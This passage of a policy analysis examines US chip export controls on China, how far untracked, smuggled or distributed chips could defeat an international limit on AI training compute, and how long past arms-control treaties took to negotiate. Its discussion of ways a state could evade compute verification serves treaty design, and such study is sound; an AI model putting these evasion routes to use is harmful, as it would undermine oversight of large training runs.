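- Their patent applications rose by 41.3%, and by 65.1% in technologies related to the controlled goods.
- Related patent applications by their Chinese suppliers of those goods rose by 361%.

The result for suppliers most closely matches the critics' argument, since Chinese toolmakers supply plants that have lost access to foreign machines. It is also the easiest to overstate, because a 361% rise can come from a low starting point and a patent application may not lead to a working product.

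Subsidies could still bias this comparison. It allows for differences between counties in each year, which removes the effect of a local government supporting all its firms, but not the effect of a national programme for particular products. One such programme, China's 2006 technology plan, supported chips, and semiconductors were among the controlled goods. The response in the study was also concentrated in private firms, while much of China's lithography effort is state-backed.

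If the 49% increase carried over to lithography and progress were proportional to spending, a 12-year project would take about 8 years. The actual effect is probably smaller, because lack of experience already constrains China's lithography effort more than lack of money does.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms, using data from 2015 to 2022. They found that being listed did not raise firms' research spending or research intensity.

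Both findings could be right. The 2007 rule covered goods, while the Entity List names companies, many of which were already spending heavily on research. Firms outside the list may also have reacted to it, as YMTC did before it was listed. If the comparison firms raised their spending for fear of being listed, the Entity List study would underestimate the effect of the controls. Its data also end too early to show much about the October 2022 rules.

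*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared applications to China's patent office in fields that American restrictions covered with those in fields they didn't. American applications fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields relative to the others, while applications from other countries and from within China did not fall significantly. This is good evidence that American companies lost interest in the Chinese market for those technologies, but weaker evidence that Chinese engineers learned less, since they can read patents filed anywhere.

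The best data on toolmakers come from company accounts. CSIS collected research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers and found very fast growth both before and after the controls, with somewhat slower growth after 2021. The spending figures are evidence against the idea that the controls alone caused the boom. But they have no comparison group, and they leave out SMEE and Huawei's own toolmaking companies, where any effect on lithography would be most visible. CSIS estimated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while Bernstein put the share at 15%.

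CSIS offers two explanations for the slowdown. Chinese toolmakers may have been hurt by losing foreign parts and advice, or their customers may have been too busy buying foreign machines while they still could. Customers did rush to buy foreign machines. Five leading foreign toolmakers sold $38 billion of products and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a congressional report described in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese plants were struggling to absorb what they had bought.

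Announcing controls in advance therefore gives China time to protect itself, as it did in December 2024 by stockpiling Samsung's HBM. The MATCH Act's 150-day period, or 240 days with the extension, could have a similar result. If ASML kept supplying immersion machines at its 2025 rate of 131 a year and a third went to China, China would receive about 29 in 240 days, more than Aishengna plans to build in 2027. The Dutch government could prevent some of these deliveries by refusing licences.

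A surge like this delays orders to Chinese toolmakers but makes Chinese chip plants less vulnerable. China's share of ASML's sales should fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, which could mean that the stockpiling is over, that Chinese plants have begun to switch suppliers, or that ASML's other customers are buying more.

The evidence suggests that the controls probably delay China's self-sufficiency in AI chips by several years, since Chinese plants would otherwise have more advanced machines and as much foreign HBM as they could afford. But the controls probably also speed up China's development of usable lithography machines, though no study has measured by how much. The delay in chips matters more for a treaty in the next few years, while the faster progress on machines might matter more for one in the late 2030s.

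### When governments give up the leverage themselves

Denial could end quickly, long before China catches up, if the governments that control the supplies decide to sell. On 8 December 2025, for example, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the processing power of the best one then allowed. The policy of case-by-case licences followed a month later. The government would collect a 25% tariff, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

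By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all were H200s, they would provide about 880,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 sales to China.

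Larger sales could have mattered more. According to a calculation in the Council on Foreign Relations article, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. For now, imported chips would mostly add to China's total computing power, because Huawei can't meet the demand it already has. That makes it doubtful that sales would slow Huawei's growth by taking its customers, as supporters hope.

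Selling China chipmaking machines would be harder to undo than selling it chips, because a lithography machine can help make new chips for many years, while a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and becomes outdated. A government that wanted to offer China something while keeping most of its leverage would therefore do better to offer chips, preferably in facilities that inspectors could visit.

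Congress is now trying to limit the president's power to allow chip sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have attached to the same defence bill, would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and their leaders have promised to investigate the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Further loosening looks less likely than it did a year ago, but the policy has changed direction too often to rely on.

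### Controls as a bargaining asset

China clearly wants some of what the controls block, since its negotiators asked for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks. It has refused to import Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the refusal is almost certainly a tactic for getting better chips, rather than a sign that China no longer needs American ones.

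In a 2025 trade truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and China paused new controls on rare earths in exchange. The opinion newsletter amuse on X cites the suspension as proof that flexible controls are valuable in negotiations, and argues that the MATCH Act would remove that flexibility. The precedent is limited, since a one-year pause in a trade dispute is a much smaller concession than a permanent limit on AI training.

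Chatham House doubts that export controls give Washington much to bargain with. It argues that smuggling weakens the controls and that better algorithms let Chinese companies do more with fewer chips, citing DeepSeek's models. This is a good argument against relying on chip controls alone, but a weaker one against their value in a negotiation. More efficient methods make every chip more useful, so a company that uses them still gains from having more chips.

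A more serious difficulty is that China may prefer to wait. If it expects to make its own chipmaking machines by the mid-2030s, access to foreign ones loses value to it each year. It would also get better terms later, because a treaty signed today would restrict transfers of the machines while China still needed them. Liu and colleagues warn that innovation in a sanctioned country can erode the sanctioning country's leverage and give both more reason to separate their economies.

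Waiting also has a drawback, because American companies would keep training larger models in the meantime. If Huawei stays as far behind Nvidia as Epoch AI's model implies, the offer of foreign chips should keep most of its value until at least the end of the decade. Whether China would accept it probably depends on whether its leaders worry more about American AI or about depending on American suppliers.

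Chinese leaders would also have to believe that an offer to relax the controls would last. They treated the ZTE case as proof that the United States could cut off supplies at any time, and American policy on the H200 chip has since changed within a year. The MATCH Act could prevent a president from offering relief on chipmaking machines without Congress, but relief written into law would be harder for the next president to withdraw. Needing Congress's approval would make a quick informal bargain more difficult, but it might matter little for a treaty, which needs Senate approval anyway.

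The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide plants. Huawei's network of shell companies makes it harder for American officials to identify which plants to restrict, and the MATCH Act's automatic coverage of subsidiaries would make concealment more valuable. Treaty inspectors would need the same ownership and location information that officials now use to deny supplies. China is unlikely to provide it unless the treaty guarantees that declaring a plant won't lead to new restrictions on it.

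## What could defeat a limit on AI training while chip production is still concentrated

A training limit could fail even if inspectors had access to nearly every chip plant, because the few chips they missed might be enough to break it. The number of chips they could safely miss depends mainly on how high the limit is, and that number falls as training methods improve.

### How many missing chips a limit can tolerate

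An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one H100 can do:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year

The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40,000 H100s running for a year. Later models may well have taken more, since the computing power used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will make 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Those chips could complete about 22 runs the size of Grok 4's each year.

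The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that 79 H100s could reach in a year. Nvidia and Huawei together should make around 24 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so losing track of one in 300,000 would leave enough for a banned run.

Other proposals would allow larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), compares several of their limits. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10²⁷. The table gives the number of H100s that could complete a run at each limit in a year, first under the assumptions above and then under those of the draft treaty.

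| Size of run | H100s needed (16-bit, 40% of peak) | H100s needed (8-bit, 50% of peak) | Runs a year with 880,000 H100e (16-bit, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 79 | 32 | 11,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 790 | 320 | 1,100 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 16,000 | 22 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 79,000 | 32,000 | 11 |

The other assumptions matter less than the limit. Training a model in three months instead of a year would take four times as many chips. Huawei's chips might perform worse than the table suggests, since H100e figures reflect only peak speed. But even at 10% of peak speed, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could complete five training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year.

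### How algorithmic progress lowers the number

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, so about 1,500 H100s could do what originally took 40,000. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. The draft treaty exempts groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s, and after three years that exemption would have to be smaller than a single H100.

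The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far, and gets a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

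Estimates of how fast training methods are improving measure how quickly developers can match a level that somebody else has already reached. Developers can copy published methods or train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's training, not the large one's. That overstates how fast methods are improving, but it may be the right measure for a treaty, because a hidden project could also learn from existing models.

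The lowest estimates come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, compares small models trained with old and new methods. A modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain is over 20,000 times, or about 2.2 times a year. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, also by Gundlach, estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same.

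If gains depend on scale in this way, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow efficiency improvements, and the limit would hold longer than past trends imply. But this result rests on extrapolating from runs at least 100,000 times smaller, and the experiments did not test better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress.

Small samples explain some of the remaining disagreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and reports reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. Its main statistical method gives 6. One pair of models released about a month apart differed fivefold in computing power, which would compound to an absurd 240 million times a year (5¹²). Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

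| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | H100s needed after three years, starting from 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 9,800 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 3,600 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1,500 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 190 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 40 |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | 10 or fewer |

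No single row is very reliable, but most of the estimates that include recent models are above a factor of 3, so a treaty designed around that factor would have little margin.

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research into AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett argues that some such restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months.

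### Chips already sold

Tracking new production would not account for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, and attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year.

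Most of the existing chips are in places that are easier to inspect. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Owners can keep their chips abroad, but customs records suggest that the chips are similarly concentrated by country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

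Delay makes the search much larger because the stock of AI computing power is growing so quickly. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so two-thirds of the year-end total was less than a year old. Nvidia's output in 2026 should add about as much computing power as existed at the start of that year.

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that chips rented by OpenAI stay in use for several years because the contracts are long, but the length of a contract is weak evidence of when a chip will fail. Suppose a tenth of a hidden stock failed each year. After five years, 59% of the chips would still work (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and if training methods had improved threefold each year, those chips could do far more than the whole stock could at the start. Waiting for old chips to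 wear out would therefore help only if the restrictions on research slowed the improvement in training methods.

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the stock to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 290,000 H100e would be enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year.

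Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the reported chips, and courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations. Second, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each probably handled, which gave a median of 700,000.

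ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000, but it shares some of its method with Epoch AI's, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

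If China joined a treaty, it could find many of these chips itself by promising not to punish the owners. The United States would then have to judge whether China had declared them all, without sales records to compare against.

Searching for data centres would help only with large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

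Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Also, nobody in the test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. A site that size could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

A government could also break the limit openly, using chips that inspectors had already counted. If it withdrew from the treaty and connected 880,000 H100e, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 16 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on other states' willingness to respond. Destroying existing chips and closing the plants might force a government to rebuild for a decade or more before it could try, but would also end the use of AI that their treaty is meant to preserve.

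### Training across separate sites

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. Researchers have greatly reduced how much data the sites need to exchange. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The training took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is well below the level the draft treaty bans but above the level at which the treaty requires approval. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing improvements in 2026.

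Someone breaking a treaty has a good reason to spread chips across several sites, despite the advantages of keeping them together. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Eight such sites would have the 40,000 chips in the Grok 4 calculation, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, two exempt clusters of 16 H100s could jointly reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

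Barnett suggests that governments could respond by lowering the exempt size, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But he expects that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks, and lowering the exempt size would bring many more owners under inspection. Spreading a project across more sites also increases the violator's risk of being reported, since it usually takes more staff. Tracking chips would help only with those that inspectors had already found.

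### What a limit on training compute leaves out

Training compute is an indirect measure of what governments want to control. Developers can improve a finished model by training it further or by letting it work longer on each problem. Reasoning models do the latter, so their capabilities depend partly on computing power used after training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count these later stages.

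The draft treaty caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, but an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could pass that cap in about ten weeks, on the same assumptions the draft uses for new models. Exempting such clusters therefore leaves the treaty much weaker against someone improving an existing model than against someone training a large one from scratch.

Barnett replies that if dangerous capabilities required a lot of computing power after training, they would still need large clusters, which inspectors could monitor. This is reasonable for models that have to work on a problem for a very long time. Monitoring clusters would not help against an entirely different approach to AI that needed little computing power at any stage, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not withstand one.

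Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. An earlier treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet at least once a year to review it. But each reduction makes violations harder to detect. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. At Ho's factor of 10, this would happen in three years. Inspectors might be able to enforce a high initial limit but not the lower one needed a few years later.

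None of the alternatives is obviously better. Inspectors can count chips before a model exists, but they can test its capabilities only afterward. The objections are good reasons not to rely on a training limit alone, and they make the restrictions on research much more important, though those are probably harder to verify.

### AI progress as a competing deadline

Most forecasts put commercial Chinese EUV lithography after 2036. AI that can do AI research could undermine a treaty well before then. Restrictions on research depend on watching a limited number of skilled people, and a government whose AI systems could do the research would no longer need to recruit them. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

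Stopping the training of such a model would be far easier than controlling it afterwards. Barnett points out that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one can prove that they have deleted every copy. Once the model existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used even small clusters, although the number of chip plants had not changed.

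The dates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee. But forecasts have moved earlier. Ho notes that the median in Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines was originally around 2050, and that her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

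Automating research would make progress explosive if doubling the total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of training, because each improvement would then lead to a larger one. Some existing estimates are above that threshold and others are below it. Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would hold AI researchers back, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. A gain of that size would reduce the 40,000 chips in the Grok 4 calculation to less than one.

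Barnett argues that governments will not recognise the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before its developers train it, or how to tell whether a model could start producing dangerous successors. He therefore recommends acting early. He lists 15 ways for governments to lose control and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Those five involve algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, and the creation or release of dangerous models, but not the spread of chip production.

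His argument is convincing for capabilities, since developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. But it applies equally in any year, so governments cannot use it to work out how much time they have. It is also less convincing for hardware. For any given limit, governments can calculate how many missing chips would be too many and compare that number with the chips they cannot account for. The million or so chips that might remain untraced are already too many for every limit in the first table. Governments don't know whether any one owner holds enough of them to matter, but they could start finding out before agreeing on a treaty.

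## How long past treaties took to negotiate

Before a treaty limits anything, governments must agree to talk, negotiate a text, ratify it, and, if the treaty provides for inspectors, send them out. Ratification is a separate stage because a signature may show only what a country's leaders want. As *Delayed Ratification* (2011) notes, a treaty does not enter into force until enough states have ratified it. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

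The table gives the dates of these stages for eleven agreements. SALT I, START I and New START limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, and the INF Treaty banned intermediate-range missiles. The Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Agreement | Talks proposed | Talks opened | Signed or adopted | In force | Inspections began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
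| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 |
| SALT I | December 1966 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | None |
| INF Treaty | December 1979 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |
| START I | May 1982 | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 |
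| New START | April 2009 | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | None |
| Iran nuclear deal | June 2006 | October 2013 | July 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | November 2004 | September 2018 | September 2023 | January 2026 | None |
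| WHO Pandemic Agreement | March 2021 | February 2022 | May 2025 | Not yet | None |

Some of these dates are debatable, especially in the first two columns. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) dates the start of the test ban talks to 1955, but a dedicated conference opened only in 1958. Iran and the six powers had met on and off for years before October 2013. Their deal was a political commitment that nobody ratified, so the table gives the date it took effect. The inspection date for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that of the first full inspection agreement under it, with Finland.

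The next table gives the median length, in years, of the first three stages. The last column gives the median time from the opening of talks to entry into force. Some of its entries are ranges because the Pandemic Agreement isn't in force yet, and those medians depend on when it enters into force.

| Group | Agreeing to talk | Negotiating | Ratifying | Talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
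| Bilateral (4) | 1.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Multilateral (7) | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5–7 |
| With on-site inspection (6) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Without on-site inspection (5) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5–7 |
| All (11) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5–7 |

If the United States and China opened talks in 2027 and took the median time, a treaty would enter into force between 2032 and 2034. The differences between the groups mean little, because there are so few cases and the spread within each group is much larger. For example, Washington and Moscow negotiated New START in 11 months but took nine years to negotiate START I.

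Inspections usually began within three months of entry into force because governments had prepared for them during ratification. The United States set up an inspection agency for the INF Treaty in January 1988, a month after the signing. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer to begin because each state had to negotiate its own inspection agreement. The agreement covering West Germany and its neighbours took effect only in 1977, seven years after the treaty did. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities. That could be enough if inspectors had trained beforehand, but probably not if Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each still had to negotiate an inspection agreement.

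### Talks that failed or stalled

These medians are too optimistic, since every case in the table ended in an agreement. At least six other attempts belong beside them:

- The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy never became a treaty.
- NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their armies in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without result.
- The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it.
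- Six years of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.
- A treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons has had a negotiating mandate since 1995 but no sustained negotiations.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

If the six failed attempts are counted as never finishing, the median time from opening talks to entry into force rises to more than eight years. The six are well-known failures, not a random sample, so this figure shows only that leaving out failures makes the median too low, not by how much. Five of the six involved on-site inspection, as an AI treaty would.

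Outside events also interrupted several talks that later succeeded. In 1960 the test ban negotiators seemed close to agreement when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and the talks ended, according to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed*. In July 1968 President Johnson announced that the two countries had agreed to discuss strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month ended that plan, and SALT I began 15 months later, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly interrupt talks on AI.

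But a treaty can come quickly after years of failed talks. The talks on armies in Central Europe produced no treaty in more than 15 years. A new negotiation on conventional forces opened in March 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, and produced one in 20 months.

### What studies of negotiating time have found

*Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. It used a model that estimates how each factor changes the chance of unfinished talks concluding at a given moment.

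Among negotiations of similar difficulty, those with fewer parties probably take less time. The bilateral negotiations in the table above have a longer median, but they were all between nuclear rivals, while the multilateral ones include talks on fisheries and public health.

*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) studied 168 agreements. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security talks took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This is a modest reason for Washington and Beijing to write the first draft of an AI treaty themselves before taking it to the United Nations.

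*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements across different subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short life. Governments apparently bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Part of the gap may be because they choose temporary agreements for easier subjects, so adding an end date to an AI treaty might not halve the negotiating time.

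SALT I's limits on offensive weapons were to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced them, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. A five-year AI treaty might be easier to conclude than a longer one, but its restrictions on chipmaking machines would expire just as China became less dependent on foreign machines.

### Why some talks were fast

The last round of the test ban talks took 12 days. The Soviet Union had opposed on-site inspections for years. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators got around this by leaving out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors on Soviet territory. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a reason to hurry. EBSCO records that the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force 77 days after negotiators initialled the text.

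Negotiators could narrow an AI treaty in the same way. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require much less intrusive inspection than one of 10²⁴, because satellite images can reveal large data centres and smaller sites would need years to reach the higher limit. The test ban also shows the drawback of this approach, since nuclear testing moved underground and continued for decades.

New START was quick to negotiate because the negotiators could adapt the definitions and inspection procedures from START I. They also had a deadline, since START I expired in December 2009. The Iran deal relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had inspectors in the country.

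The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for a treaty that relies on a few producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, the main chemicals it covered, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. Governments agreed a framework convention in 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. They later negotiated the protocol in nine months. Like the draft AI treaty, it restricted trade with states that stayed out.

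China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They joined in the early 1990s, after the richer members agreed to pay for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes. Nvidia and TSMC have no substitute for AI chips to sell, so they would have more reason to resist a limit. China would probably want more than money.

AI chips clearly meet only one of the conditions behind the quick negotiations, the small number of producers. Two governments could also settle most of the terms, although the states that host the plants would have to agree to inspections. Negotiators have no AI treaty with working inspections to copy, and no government has adopted the draft by Scher and colleagues. Nobody can plan a shock on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, and one that came too late might not help.

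### Supplier groups

States that control an important supply can agree on export rules among themselves without a treaty. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main nuclear exporters first met in London within a year and agreed on common guidelines by September 1977. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical exports, first met in June 1985 in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Neither group needed ratification or the consent of the states whose imports it restricted.

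Governments have introduced chip controls faster still. The United States announced its broad rules in October 2022, and Japan's and the Netherlands' own controls on chipmaking machines took effect in July and September 2023. All three governments acted within a year, while a treaty usually takes five to seven years.

A supplier group mainly works by denying goods to buyers, but it can also spread monitoring. The nuclear exporters agreed to supply sensitive items only if the buyer accepted international inspection of them. The governments that control AI chips could do the same by allowing large sales only to data centres that admit inspectors. This could start well before a treaty and would give inspectors practice. It would not cover chips that China makes itself, so it would become less useful as Chinese production grows.

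Supplier groups also depend on every important supplier joining. The Dutch government's resistance to the MATCH Act suggests that even a group of three or four can be hard to hold together. If China saw such a group as hostile, later talks with China could be slower.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949 and offered to give it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about AI.

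In 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control. That September, two senior officials in charge of American science warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy kept most of the American government from considering international control until after Hiroshima. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up the following month.

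A committee under Dean Acheson, the number two at the State Department, then had consultants draft an American position. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the leading figure among them. In their report, finished in March 1946, the consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work, because a state could turn civilian plants to military use. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous activity itself. National governments and companies could operate power reactors under licence. The United States would hand over its plants and knowledge to the authority in stages.

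The report relied on denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with other isotopes so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. Other scientists soon objected that this was impractical, and it never worked. An AI treaty that depended on tamper-resistant chips before anyone had built them would carry a similar risk.

President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. His version, presented on 14 June 1946, demanded swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council's power to veto that punishment. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe find others that mattered. Under Baruch's version, mining would stay in private hands, and the process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium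 and facilities, before the United States had given up anything comparable.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to verify compliance. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report from that day on Columbia Journalism School's *1946* page. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The plan had failed by early 1947, though debate continued into 1948.

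### How long the monopoly was expected to last

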